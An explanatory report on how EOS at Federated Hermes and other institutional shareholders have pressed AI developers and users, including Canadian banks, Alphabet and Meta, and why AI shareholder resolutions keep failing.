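# What investor pressure on AI companies has achieved: EOS at Federated Hermes and other institutional shareholders

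## What is EOS, and what power do its clients have over a company?

EOS at Federated Hermes is a London-based firm that talks to companies on behalf of pension funds and other large investors, and advises those investors on how to vote their shares. Since 2018 it has pressed companies to use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. Other institutional shareholders have also pressed companies on this, including some of the largest AI developers, such as Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the parent of Facebook). Investors call this work stewardship, which means using their rights and influence to change how a company is run, through talks, votes and work on public policy. The main tool is engagement, in which an investor or its agent holds private, continuing talks with a company to seek a stated change.

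The business behind EOS began in September 1983, managing the pension funds of the Post Office and BT, the British telephone company. According to EOS at Federated Hermes' *Policy & Context Disclosure* (2026), it formed a corporate governance team in 1996 and founded EOS in 2004, after pension funds asked for help in becoming more active owners. The US firm Federated Investors bought 60% of the London business in 2018, and the two took the name Federated Hermes in 2020. Since September 2021 the US parent has owned all of the London company, which owns all of EOS. Pension plans make up 61% of the client base, and the rest includes sovereign wealth funds, foundations, insurers and asset managers. Only 8% of the client base is in the United States, compared with 43% in continental Europe and 27% in the United Kingdom, so EOS mostly represents foreign clients when it engages with a US technology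 company.

At the end of 2025, EOS advised on about $2.4 trillion of clients' assets in more than 25,000 holdings, according to EOS at Federated Hermes' *Activities & Outcomes Report 2025* (2026). The figure in March 2025 was $2.1 trillion in over 18,000 companies. EOS cannot buy or sell shares, because it "does not itself manage investments", according to its *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research & Analysis* (2025). Part of the total is corporate debt and money-market holdings, which carry no vote at a company's annual meeting. Federated Hermes' *Policy and Context Disclosure* (2026) defines stewardship to include the "allocation, management and oversight of capital", but the clients and their fund managers handle allocation, deciding which companies get the money.

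### How an engagement runs

EOS concentrates on roughly 300 companies. It chooses them by screening its clients' combined holdings for the size of the stake, how much the issue matters financially and how likely engagement is to succeed. It agrees its priorities with clients in a rolling three-year plan, then sets objectives for each company. It talks mostly to the chair, the lead independent director and the heads of board committees. In 2025 it engaged each of these companies five times on average.

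Since 2009 it has tracked each objective through four milestones:

1. EOS raises the concern at the appropriate level of the company.
2. The company acknowledges it as a serious investor concern that deserves a response.
3. The company develops a credible strategy, or sets stretching targets.
4. The company carries out the strategy or other measures.

Even small changes can take years. In 2022 EOS asked ServiceNow, a US software company, to raise the minimum amount of company stock its chief executive must hold, which was then three times base salary. EOS repeated the request in 2023 and 2024, and the company acknowledged the feedback. In 2025 ServiceNow raised the minimum to six times salary, an inexpensive change that was already common among its peers.

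Across all its work in 2025, EOS at Federated Hermes reported discussing 1,361 objectives with 859 companies. It recorded progress of at least one milestone on 711 objectives, and completed 169. EOS writes the objectives and judges the progress, though it asks the companies to fact-check its case studies. A completed objective is good evidence that a company did something EOS had asked for, but weaker evidence that it did so because EOS asked, since the board may already have been working on the measure or may have been responding to a regulator.

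If private talks stall, EOS can bring in other investors, speak at the company's annual meeting (normally after warning the company), or recommend votes against directors. The last step on its own escalation scale is to file a shareholder resolution, a proposal that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting. In the United States these votes are usually advisory, so the board may ignore even a majority. EOS prefers to stay private for as long as it can because it believes publicity would damage the trust that gives it access to companies.

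The votes belong to the clients, and each client keeps its own voting policy and full discretion over the final decision. Most adopt EOS's guidelines because a shared policy is cheaper, and a client that wants a bespoke policy pays extra. EOS relies on Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a US firm that researches shareholder votes. For companies outside a priority list, ISS applies the guidelines and EOS staff generally do not review the result. EOS has recently changed how it describes this arrangement. In its *Q4 2025 Voting Report* to HESTA, an Australian pension fund, EOS wrote that it had "made voting recommendations". In its *Q1 2026 Voting Report* (2026), it wrote that it had "implemented your vote policy", which attributes the decision more clearly to the client.

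EOS provided its voting service at 13,516 meetings in 2025, and at 63% of them at least one vote went against management. EOS calls such a vote a strong signal that it uses with care, but these votes are so frequent that many must come from standing rules rather than failed talks. A vote against a director also doesn't usually remove the director. At Walt Disney in 2025, after several years of complaints about executive pay, EOS opposed the chair of the board's pay committee, who won 89% of the vote.

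EOS also gives no voting recommendations for unlisted companies, which excludes any AI developer whose shares do not trade on an exchange. Under its *2025 public voting guidelines* (2025) for North America, EOS will not apply a guideline in a region where doing so would look like an attempt to influence control of a company.

### What EOS asks of companies on AI

EOS has engaged companies on digital rights since 2012 and on the wider effects of digital governance since 2018. Its first paper on AI, *Investor Expectations on Responsible AI and Data Governance* (2019), was based on six principles: trust, transparency, action to avoid unintended consequences, integrity, accountability and safety. It also used the idea of "three lines of defence" from risk management. The first line is ethics, the second combines risk control, governance and audit, and the third is responsible use built into the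 company's strategy and daily operations.

*EOS Digital Rights Principles* (2022), which EOS at Federated Hermes wrote with social media and other data-heavy businesses in mind, made more specific requests. EOS asked companies to disclose why they use algorithms, what each system optimises for and which variables it takes into account. It also said that users should be able to decide whether an algorithm shapes what they see, and that companies should remove unintended racial and gender bias. It wanted companies to set minimum ages, report how they enforce them, and disclose the percentage of revenue that comes from underage users. Outsiders could use that percentage to judge a company year after year, which most of the other requests don't allow.

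The current requests date from April 2025, when EOS published its Digital Governance Principles, set out in Federated Hermes' *Governance Principles*. They apply to any company with a material exposure to AI, whether it builds the technology or buys it:

| Area | What EOS asks for |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Clear accountability for AI and data, with suitable expertise on the board |
| Published principles | A public statement covering transparency, accountability, bias, privacy and other main risks |
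| No-go areas | A list of technologies and uses that the company considers unethical or too risky |
| Lobbying | Disclosure of lobbying, and support for consistent rules across markets |
| Privacy and expression | User consent for data collection, care with facial recognition, clear handling of government data requests |
| Children | Priority for young people and "child-safe AI" in development and deployment |
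| Energy and water | Assessment of energy use by model, by hardware and across the firm; less water use in data centres |
| Workforce | Disclosure of the expected effects of AI on jobs, and plans for retraining |

Most of these requests concern process and disclosure. A company can meet many of them by forming a committee and publishing a document, which makes them easy to grant and check but limits how much they can change. The request for no-go areas goes further because it implies that a company will give up some business, though the company chooses the areas itself. The list does not ask developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities or to state the conditions under which they would stop training one. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, is mentioned only in the business case, as a reason to put good governance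 in place early.

EOS's requests are narrow because its clients owe duties to pensioners and savers, so it has to argue that each request protects the value of an investment. For instance, it cites research by the consultancy Bain, which found that companies with a comprehensive, responsible approach to AI earn twice the return on their AI spending. This doesn't establish whether responsibility produces the returns or whether well-run companies have both.

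### Selling, voting and paying for the work

Shareholders who object to a company's conduct can ordinarily sell their shares, but an index fund cannot sell for that reason because it is designed to hold every company in a market index. A board that refuses an index investor's request knows that the investor will still own shares next year. The investor can therefore influence the company only by speaking up and voting its shares.

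Many investors also lack the vote. In a pooled fund, which combines the money of many investors, the manager normally holds the voting rights. In its 2025 implementation statement for a pension scheme, the publisher Hachette explains that the trustee follows the fund managers' voting and engagement policies where the scheme's money is in pooled funds, which is the usual arrangement. A trustee in that situation can't vote in support of EOS's principles, even if it agrees with all of them. It can question the manager or move to another one, but both affect the company only indirectly.

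So a good deal depends on whether fund managers want to do stewardship, and the legal scholars and economists Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Scott Hirst gave a reason for doubt in *The Agency Problems of Institutional Investors* (2017). A manager bears the full cost of an engagement but earns only a small fee on any gain. Some invented numbers show how lopsided this can be. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and a manager's index funds hold 5% of it, or $500 million. The manager spends $200,000 on an engagement that raises the company's value by 1%, or $100 million. The investors in its funds gain $5 million, twenty-five times the cost. The manager charges a yearly fee of 0.1% of assets, so its own income rises by

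0.001 × 0.05 × $100 million = $5,000 a year.

At that rate, the manager needs forty years to recover what it spent. To break even within one year, the engagement would have to raise the company's value by 40%. It doesn't win the manager customers either, because every rival fund that tracks the same index holds the same company and gains from the same rise. It therefore makes sense for such a manager to spend little on stewardship, even when its investors would gladly pay for more.

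This argument applies only partly to EOS, because its clients pay it to engage, and a pension fund that owns its shares keeps the whole gain on them. But the fund's stake in any one company is small, which is the problem that pooling the work is meant to solve. Suppose fifty pension funds each own 0.02% of the same invented company, a stake worth $2 million. If the shares rise 1%, each fund gains $20,000. No fund would spend $200,000 on its own to get that, but if all fifty share the cost, each pays $4,000 and ends up $16,000 better off.

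Pooling does not stop free riding, however. The fifty funds together own 1% of the company, so $99 million of the $100 million gain goes to shareholders who paid nothing. Any one fund could leave the pool, save its $4,000 and still collect its $20,000 as long as the rest carried on. A service like this is therefore likely to exist but be thinly staffed, and the figures for EOS at Federated Hermes are consistent with this. In March 2025 it had 30 full-time engagement staff, or about one for every ten core companies. EOS also engaged 559 other companies during the year, and the same staff review votes.

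Another reply is that large pension funds are universal owners, investors so widely diversified that their returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. Suppose an AI company saves $50 million by leaving out a safeguard against fraud, and the resulting fraud costs other listed companies $200 million. Someone who owns shares only in the AI company is better off. A fund that owns 0.02% of every company gains $10,000 on the AI company but loses $40,000 on the others, so it wants the safeguard even though the safeguard lowers the AI company's profit. Such a fund also gains whenever a standard spreads through a market, so a set of principles that EOS writes once and takes to hundreds of companies is more useful to it than a single engagement. In its *Public Engagement Report Q2 2026* (2026), EOS at Federated Hermes applies this reasoning to Europe, where it sees a large base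 of broadly diversified investors. In *Meeting the stewardship goals of universal owners* (2026), EOS chair Leon Kamhi also concludes from this reasoning that stewardship must reach beyond companies to public policy.

The universal-owner argument explains why an investor would want a safer AI industry much better than it explains why a company would agree to the investor's request. The founder of the imaginary AI company, whose wealth is mostly in its shares, has no stake in the $200 million of losses elsewhere. EOS could still argue that fraud will expose the company itself to lawsuits and regulation, which would give the company its own reason to agree. Unless that is true, EOS is asking the board to give up profit to protect shares that other people hold in other companies.

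Some managers have begun to let fund investors choose how the fund votes on their behalf. In 2025 Vanguard, the US index-fund manager, offered investors in certain funds a choice of five policies under its *Proxy Voting Pilot*. One follows the company's board, one copies the way other shareholders vote, and one is Vanguard's own. The other two, from outside advisers, are Egan-Jones's "wealth-focused" policy and Glass Lewis's environmental, social and governance policy. This gives small investors some say, but only among ready-made policies, and their choices could as easily move votes towards management as away from it. It also doesn't let investors put their own questions to a board.

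EOS's clients do get their questions to boards, and their inability to sell may even help, because a director has more reason to spend time on a shareholder who will still be there in ten years. EOS at Federated Hermes' *EOS Stewardship* reports that almost half of the firm's engagements have lasted more than nine years, and that in 2025 it spoke with the chief executive or chair at 73 of its core companies, about a quarter of them. It also cites a 2017 study in which each in-person meeting made progress about 5% more likely, though companies that agree to meet may already be inclined to change.

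A company can also refuse EOS's requests after years of talks. From 2018 EOS asked one company to set a minimum shareholding for its chief executive, widen its rules for reclaiming executives' pay to cover reputational harm, and limit executives' use of their shares as collateral for loans. EOS withholds the company's name, but the footnotes to the case cite Amazon's proxy statement, the document a company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. By 2025 the company required directors, but not the chief executive, to hold a minimum number of shares, and it still did not limit the use of shares as collateral. It considered both of these requested changes unnecessary. Its rules for reclaiming pay did not mention reputational harm. EOS discontinued the objective but plans to keep talking to the company about pay.

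## What have companies changed after EOS engaged them on AI?

EOS has had more success on AI with Canadian banks. In three published cases, the bank did most of what EOS had asked, three or four years after EOS first raised the subject. Each bank also had other reasons to act, and at two of them a shareholder had filed a resolution on AI.

### Canadian banks

EOS says it first discussed AI with senior leaders of the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) in 2020. In 2021 CIBC presented an early version of its AI principles at an investor event, and EOS wrote afterwards to ask whether the bank would finish and publish them. EOS raised the risk of biased algorithms and data in 2023. At a later meeting the bank indicated that it would include the principles in its future reporting, and in July 2024 it published them as its Trustworthy AI Commitment.

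The commitment is short, with one sentence on each of six principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability, privacy and security (CIBC, 2024). On fairness, for example, the bank promises to assess its use of AI so as to minimise inappropriate bias, but it names no test or threshold. The bank does not mention investors in the commitment, but says its principles align with guidance from the US standards agency NIST, the OECD and Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI).

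OSFI was already writing new rules. It published a draft guideline on the risks of models in November 2023 and took comments until March 2024, less than four months before CIBC published its principles. The final version, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), takes effect in May 2027, and OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that it covers AI and machine learning. CIBC had also been building its own controls. In 2023 it gave all staff guidelines on generative AI and set up a council to oversee the technology's adoption, according to CIBC's *Sustainability Report 2023*.

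CIBC would probably have had AI principles by 2024 without EOS. EOS is more likely to have influenced the decision to publish them, because a bank can usually satisfy its regulator with an internal document, and EOS had been asking for a public one since 2021.

EOS has a weaker claim to the second change it lists. In March 2025 CIBC became the first major Canadian bank to sign the federal government's September 2023 voluntary code of conduct on advanced generative AI. Signatories promise to build safeguards into their AI tools, test them for weaknesses and monitor any harm the tools cause. EOS does not report asking CIBC to sign, but MÉDAC, a Quebec shareholder rights group, did so in a resolution it filed for the bank's 2025 annual meeting. CIBC's *Proxy Circular* (2025) prints the resolution and states that MÉDAC withdrew it after discussions with the bank. The board's reply confirms that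 CIBC had signed.

MÉDAC wasn't solely responsible for CIBC's decision to sign either. MoneySense's *Shareholders push for ethical AI use at Canada's biggest companies* reports that MÉDAC made the same request to 14 Canadian companies and withdrew it at five or more after useful talks. Many of the banks said they would sign soon, but only CIBC had done so when the article appeared. Some companies objected that the code was meant for firms that develop AI. CIBC by then had a bank-wide AI framework and an office to enforce it, so signing probably required little new work. In its announcement, CIBC (2025) presented the signature as reinforcing an existing commitment.

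EOS itself credits a shareholder resolution for Royal Bank of Canada's disclosure of its AI principles. In 2020 EOS asked the bank to consider publishing its AI principles and making one director responsible for AI. The bank already had principles in an internal paper and on the website of Borealis AI, its research centre, but not on its own site. In 2023 a shareholder filed a resolution on AI governance and then withdrew it, and the bank disclosed five principles "in response to the proposal", according to Federated Hermes (2023). The bank never made one director responsible for AI, and told EOS that it relied on the whole board's expertise. EOS judged its request "substantially met".

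Bank of Montreal is a similar case without the resolution. EOS raised AI with the bank in 2020 and learned in 2021 that it already had a council overseeing trustworthy AI, so EOS asked it to disclose more. In 2023 the bank described a Responsible AI and Data Ethics Forum in its sustainability report. EOS had also wanted an assessment of the impact of the bank's automated decisions, but Federated Hermes' *Bank of Montreal (BMO) case study* (2024) does not list one among the changes. The case study cites the bank's rank of 16th out of 50 in the Evident AI Index, but the index compares banks' AI capabilities, so it shows little about how responsibly they use them.

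In EOS's favour, it raised AI with all three banks in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made it a pressing subject for boards. But none of the banks published much until 2023 or 2024, when customers, regulators and other shareholders were also asking about AI. Each bank had some of its principles or oversight in place before disclosing them. EOS's most plausible contribution was helping to make them public. Disclosure lets outsiders hold a bank to what it has said, but it doesn't necessarily change how the bank approves loans.

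### Alphabet and Project Maven

EOS began talks with Alphabet on responsible AI in April 2018, asking how Google Search and YouTube ranked content. In June, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI principles, which included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

Federated Hermes' *Alphabet* (2020), EOS's own account of the engagement, does not claim that EOS's first talks led to the principles, though a reader could easily infer it because the account mentions the principles directly after the talks. It doesn't report that EOS asked for the principles, and the changes it lists begin in January 2019. It also leaves out Project Maven, which explains the principles much better than the talks do.

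Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. The contract became public in March 2018, and by April more than 3,000 employees had signed a petition, Fortune (2018) reported. They asked Pichai to cancel the work and to write, publish and enforce a policy against building warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) puts the signatures at about 4,000 and describes the decision not to renew the contract as a response to the protest. The head of Google's cloud business told staff on 1 June that the company would let the contract lapse, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The principles came out the same month and included the policy on weapons that employees had asked for. EOS had been asking about search results and videos.

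EOS's own requests came afterwards, starting in October 2018, when it asked Google to show how it was applying the principles. It asked again on an investor call in December. Google set up an advisory council on AI ethics in March 2019 and closed it ten days later. EOS then wrote to the chair of Alphabet's board. In June it publicly called for stronger board oversight of AI, on behalf of clients with more than $5.7 billion invested in the company, according to Funds Europe's *Hermes EOS urges Alphabet to lead responsible AI practice* (2019). EOS wanted an independent board committee to assess the risks Alphabet's products posed to society, and it raised its concerns with directors at the annual meeting.

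The changes that EOS lists fit these requests to different degrees:

- In January 2019 Google published a 30-page paper on AI governance. EOS counts this as a response to its October request, but the paper covers five areas where companies and others need to work together, such as safety and legal liability. That is not the same as showing how Google had applied its principles to a product.
- From 2019 Google released tools that help developers test AI systems for fairness and explain their results. It also worked with outside groups to assess the effects of its facial recognition tools on human rights. This is closer to what EOS had asked for, though Google had a commercial reason to make its software for developers more useful.
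- In November 2020 Alphabet widened the remit of its board's audit committee to include data privacy, civil rights and human rights.

EOS's claim to credit is strongest for the last of these changes. It had asked for board oversight for more than a year, and in 2020 it helped lead the filing of a shareholder resolution for a committee on human rights risks. Within months, the board added human rights to an existing committee's duties. This was less than EOS wanted, but EOS described it as "closer to meeting our request". Private talks alone didn't achieve the change, since EOS had also used the press, the annual meeting and the resolution.

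On 4 February 2025 Google removed the most restrictive part of the principles, a list of four "Applications we will not pursue". The list had covered weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that break international law (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). Google did not need shareholders' consent to delete it. Two months later EOS published its current principles, which include a request for no-go areas. This is one of EOS's most demanding requests, and Google had already met it for almost seven years before deleting the list.

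Google's staff had also lost much of their influence. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and went ahead despite an open letter against the deal signed by about 1,000 people. The agreement states that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits.

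### Child safety

In 2025 EOS turned to the risks that AI poses to children, working with Nomisha Kurian, a researcher at the University of Warwick. It held talks with companies in the United States, China and Japan, which Teverson and Pandit, in *Mitigating AI risks to children*, describe. The companies told EOS about a range of measures:

| Company | Measures discussed |
|---|---|
| Apple | Nudity detection and parental approval in tools such as FaceTime |
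| Meta | Parental permission for changes to settings |
| Baidu | A child-friendly chatbot, still in development; watermarks on AI-generated video |
| Kuaishou | A separate mode for minors; time limits; refunds when children send money to creators |
| Weibo | A mode for minors that works across devices and shows only approved content; labels on AI content |
| LY Corp | Safe search and filtering of prompts; advice from child safety experts |

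Some of these measures would protect children more directly than a statement of principles. But Teverson and Pandit, who both work for EOS, don't report that any company adopted a measure because EOS asked, and they record no milestone. They say part of the purpose was to learn what the companies consider good practice. EOS encouraged Meta to be more transparent but reported no result.

Regulation explains many of the measures better than EOS's engagement does. Teverson and Pandit themselves describe the modes for minors at Asian companies as driven by regulation, and they note that Weibo acted before labels for AI content became mandatory. Companies in Europe face the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act and the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual revenue. In the United States, parents have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, alleging that chatbots contributed to children's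 suicides and self-harm. Neither company had listed shares at the time, so EOS's clients had no votes to cast at either one.

The published record shows that EOS has had access to the right people at Apple and Meta, but not yet that it obtained a change at either company. EOS has talked to Apple about children since 2018 and to Meta since 2022, so it may have had some influence that it hasn't documented.

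### EOS's own scorecard

Case studies are a selection of the better results, so a fairer test would include the failures. Federated Hermes' *2025 Annual Review* for one client, the British Coal Staff Superannuation Scheme, goes some way towards this. EOS engaged 510 companies and moved about 42% of its objectives forward by at least one milestone during the year. It closed 149 objectives, with these results:

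| How the objective ended | Number |
|---|---:|
| Completed in full | 59 |
| Completed for the most part | 25 |
| Completed in part | 30 |
| Dropped after the company disagreed | 7 |
| Dropped after the company failed to respond | 2 |
| Dropped after the company had improved somewhat | 4 |
| Dropped because it had ceased to matter | 10 |
| Replaced by a new objective or issue | 12 |

EOS closed another 26 for administrative reasons, when it removed companies from its programme.

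The staff member who handles the engagement chooses the result from a menu, and EOS says this is "necessarily a subjective assessment" in most cases. In nearly half of the 114 completed objectives, the company had made only part or most of the change. The 42% figure is an even looser measure because it includes objectives on which EOS had only raised its concern.

The table shows only nine objectives closed because a company disagreed or didn't respond. This may understate how often companies refuse, because an objective can stay open for years while a company declines to act. For example, EOS pursued an objective on executive shareholdings from 2018 to 2025, and it would have appeared as a refusal only in 2025.

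None of these figures is specific to AI. EOS reports its progress under four broad headings (environmental, social, governance, and strategy, risk and communication) and publishes no separate success rate for AI. Outsiders can't calculate one from the headings either, because EOS filed its AI objective at Royal Bank of Canada under social and the one at Alphabet under strategy, risk and communication.

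Even an objective scorecard would not show what EOS caused. Suppose EOS asks 100 banks to publish AI principles and 60 do, but so do 50 of 100 similar banks that it never contacted. EOS would record 60 completed objectives, though its requests would account for only about ten of them. EOS publishes the number of objectives completed but has no comparison group from which to estimate how many it caused.

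### What independent studies have found

Academic studies of private engagement have found encouraging results, though none of the three below concerns AI. The best known is *Active Ownership* (2015), by the finance researchers Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li. They studied a large asset manager's records of 2,152 engagements with 613 US companies on environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. The manager succeeded in 18% of them. In the year after an engagement began, the company's shares beat their expected return by 2.3% on average, and by 7.1% where the engagement succeeded. Unsuccessful engagements had no measurable effect on the share price.

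That pattern is consistent with engagement adding value, but the manager did not choose companies at random, and a well-run company that is about to do better may also be more willing to grant an investor's request. The manager also decided what counted as success, as EOS does. The 18% isn't directly comparable with EOS's 42%, because a milestone may be only a step towards the change EOS wants.

*Returns to Shareholder Activism* (2009), by Marco Becht, Julian Franks, Colin Mayer and Stefano Rossi, examines the Hermes UK Focus Fund, which came from the same London business as EOS. The fund bought large stakes in underperforming British companies and pressed them, mostly in private, to sell divisions, replace executives or return cash. The researchers had access to its internal records for 1998 to 2004. The fund beat the British market by 4.9% a year after fees, and they traced most of the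 gain to its engagements rather than its choice of shares. This is stronger evidence of cause because they could follow a demand from the fund's files to a public announcement and then to the share price.

The result doesn't easily apply to EOS. The Focus Fund picked a few dozen companies, held large enough stakes to worry their boards and could sell when it had finished. EOS has neither large stakes nor the option to sell, and the effect of its AI requests on profits is much harder to see than the effect of selling a division.

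Florian Heeb and Julian Kölbel addressed the attribution problem more directly in *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (2024), a field experiment that randomly selected which companies were asked to commit to a science-based climate target. Companies that were asked were more likely to commit, and because the two groups differed only by chance, the request is the likely cause. Like a bank's AI principles, a climate commitment is public, specific and cheap to make, so the experiment gives some reason to think that EOS's requests to banks had an effect. It provides less evidence about requests that would cost a company revenue.

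### Which companies and changes the record covers

EOS's best-documented cases on AI are at banks, which mostly use it to serve customers and assess risks. Banks published principles, described their oversight and, in one case, signed a voluntary code. These changes matter to customers whose loans depend on an algorithm, but they have little effect on how the most capable AI models are built.

There is less evidence from the companies that train frontier models. EOS's detailed account of its engagement with Alphabet ends in 2020, three years before Google released Gemini, and covers search results, hateful videos, biased algorithms and the duties of the board. Its 2025 talks with Meta on AI and children covered parental permission and transparency. EOS does not report, in either case, asking how the company tests a new model for dangerous capabilities or what would make it delay a release.

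## Why do shareholder resolutions on AI fail?

When private talks stall, shareholders can put their request to a vote. No resolution on AI has yet won a majority at a US company. At Alphabet and Meta the founders hold enough votes to defeat any resolution, but most of the other shareholders have voted against the AI resolutions too.

### The record at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Support for AI proposals at these three companies averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. Most of the 2026 results below also come from Glass Lewis. The result on Meta's chatbots comes from corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*, and the results on misinformation and water at Alphabet come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which tabulates the company's filing with the Securities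 and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

| Company | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---:|
| Amazon | Report on how data centres and AI affect its climate commitments | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of the data used to train AI | 12.3% |
| Meta | Report on the risks of the data used to train AI | 10.2% |
| Alphabet | Outside assessment of ways to reduce AI misinformation | 9.3% |
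| Alphabet | Report on climate goals and data centres | 7.4% |
| Meta | Report on climate commitments and data centres | 6.9% |
| Meta | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% |
| Alphabet | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Advisory council on AI, centred on workers | 0.001% |

These ten results average 7.6%, or 8.5% without the last one, which is weak evidence of what investors think. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) lists the AI council proposal among five shareholder proposals presented at the meeting, but Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* (2026) lists only four on the printed ballot, and the council is not one of them. A shareholder probably raised it at the meeting, after nearly everyone had voted.

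Support for proposals that were voted on for a second year hardly changed. The data proposal went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet, and the climate proposal at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. So most of the fall in average support between 2025 and 2026 came from a change in the mix of proposals. The much larger fall from 2024 to 2025 is harder to explain. More of the proposals in 2025 were about the environmental effects of AI, but investors may also have become less willing to support any of the proposals.

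Church pension funds and sustainable investment firms filed some of the proposals, but the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the one on training data. Technology companies received 28% of the proposals that opponents of environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing submitted in 2026, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), and AI was among their most common subjects. These groups' proposals on social topics averaged only 2% support at technology companies, so the data proposal did unusually well for a conservative sponsor.

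*The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) counted 20 AI proposals across the US market in 2026, up from 18 in 2025 and 12 in 2024. Support in 2026 ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%. The best results came in 2024, when the AFL-CIO, the US union federation, asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and publish ethical guidelines for it. Its proposals won more than a third of the vote at Apple and more than 40% at Netflix, neither of which has shares with extra votes.

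### Founder control

Alphabet has dual-class shares, meaning that some shares carry more votes than others. Each Class A share has one vote, and each Class B share, held mostly by the founders and other insiders, has ten. A third class has none. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 5.82 billion Class A shares and 836 million Class B shares, which gives Class B 8.36 billion votes, or 59% of the total. If every Class A shareholder voted for a resolution and every Class B shareholder voted against it, the resolution would get 41% of the votes and fail.

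To estimate what outside shareholders wanted, one can take the Class B votes out of the result. On the training-data proposal, shareholders cast 12.370 billion votes, including abstentions, and 1.511 billion were in favour:

1.511 ÷ 12.370 = 12.2%

Now suppose that all 8.358 billion Class B votes went against the proposal, and remove them from the total:

1.511 ÷ (12.370 − 8.358) = 37.7%

That is three times the official figure, but it is an upper estimate. If some Class B holders didn't vote, the calculation removes too many votes from the total and overstates outside support. If only 90% of Class B votes were cast, for example, outside support would be about 31%. Outside support would also be lower than estimated if some Class B holders voted in favour, because some of the 1.511 billion votes would be theirs.

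The proposal loses even on the upper estimate, with about 2.45 billion outside votes against it. Founder control made the defeat certain, but the proposal would also have failed under an ordinary share structure.

The proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote officially received 31% support, but the same calculation puts support among outside shareholders at about 96%. These shareholders will oppose the founders almost unanimously when they agree with a request. They did not agree with most of the requests on AI. Their estimated support was 29% for the assessment of misinformation and 11% for oversight by the audit committee.

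The same applies at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes. If he cast all of them against the data proposal, the 10.2% it received came to at least 26% of other shareholders' votes, though that is still probably well short of a majority.

Amazon has no high-vote share class, so its results need no such correction, yet its best result on an AI-related proposal was only 18.4%. A similar climate proposal at Alphabet received about 23%, excluding Class B votes. The figures are close enough to suggest that outside shareholders at both companies viewed the request similarly.

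### What the proposals request

Many investors think shareholders should not tell a board how to organise its work. Glass Lewis concluded from the 2026 votes that investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal's sponsor has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. For example, the Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian group, filed a proposal at Alphabet for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. SHARE wanted the audit committee's charter to cover the responsible development of AI and its risks to human rights. An investor could share that concern but doubt that a committee already busy with the accounts should handle it.

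Alphabet's board replied that the whole board oversees AI, with help from its committees. It answered the proposal on misinformation by pointing to its published reports and to more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to make its AI systems produce harmful content. An investor who finds such answers adequate has little reason to ask for another report.

EOS rejects some proposals on the same grounds. According to Federated Hermes' *Public Engagement Report* (2026), some of the 2026 proposals on human rights in high-risk regions, many of them at technology companies, were "overly prescriptive or lacked clear financial relevance". It assesses AI proposals against its Digital Governance Principles, which led to the following votes in 2026:

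| Proposal | Vote under clients' policies |
|---|---|
| Meta: risks of external data used to train AI | For |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta: climate goals and data centres | For |
| Walmart: effects of AI and automation on workers | For |
| Largest Canadian banks: "human first" AI in decisions and lending | For |
| IBM: methods of removing bias from AI models | Against |

EOS opposed the IBM proposal after reviewing IBM's practices and drawing on past talks with the company. This is a reasonable use of private engagement, since an investor who already has an answer doesn't need to demand it publicly. But outsiders can't check what IBM told EOS, and a public report would have informed shareholders without that access.

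Overall, under their voting policies, EOS's clients supported 226 (56%) of the 404 US shareholder resolutions they voted on in the first half of 2026. They are much more willing to support resolutions than the average investor.

Poor drafting can't explain all of the failures. The data proposal only requested a yearly report on the risks of using improper data, what the company does about them and how it measures success. It left the board free to decide what to do, yet most outside votes at Alphabet went against it. The ten proposals were also modest compared with the risks the most capable models might pose. None would have required a company to test its models for dangerous capabilities or to state when it would delay a release.

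### The large index managers

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run the largest index funds and have weak incentives to spend money on stewardship. Their votes matter most at companies like Amazon, where no founder can outvote everyone else.

Vanguard and BlackRock have supported very few proposals on social or environmental subjects, the categories that include most AI proposals. In the 2024 season, Vanguard's funds backed none of about 400 such proposals in the United States, and BlackRock backed about 4% of 493 worldwide. Both managers said many of the proposals were too prescriptive or had too little to do with a company's financial value. These totals cover much more than AI and don't show how either manager voted on any particular AI proposal, but they suggest that sponsors probably couldn't count on either manager's support.

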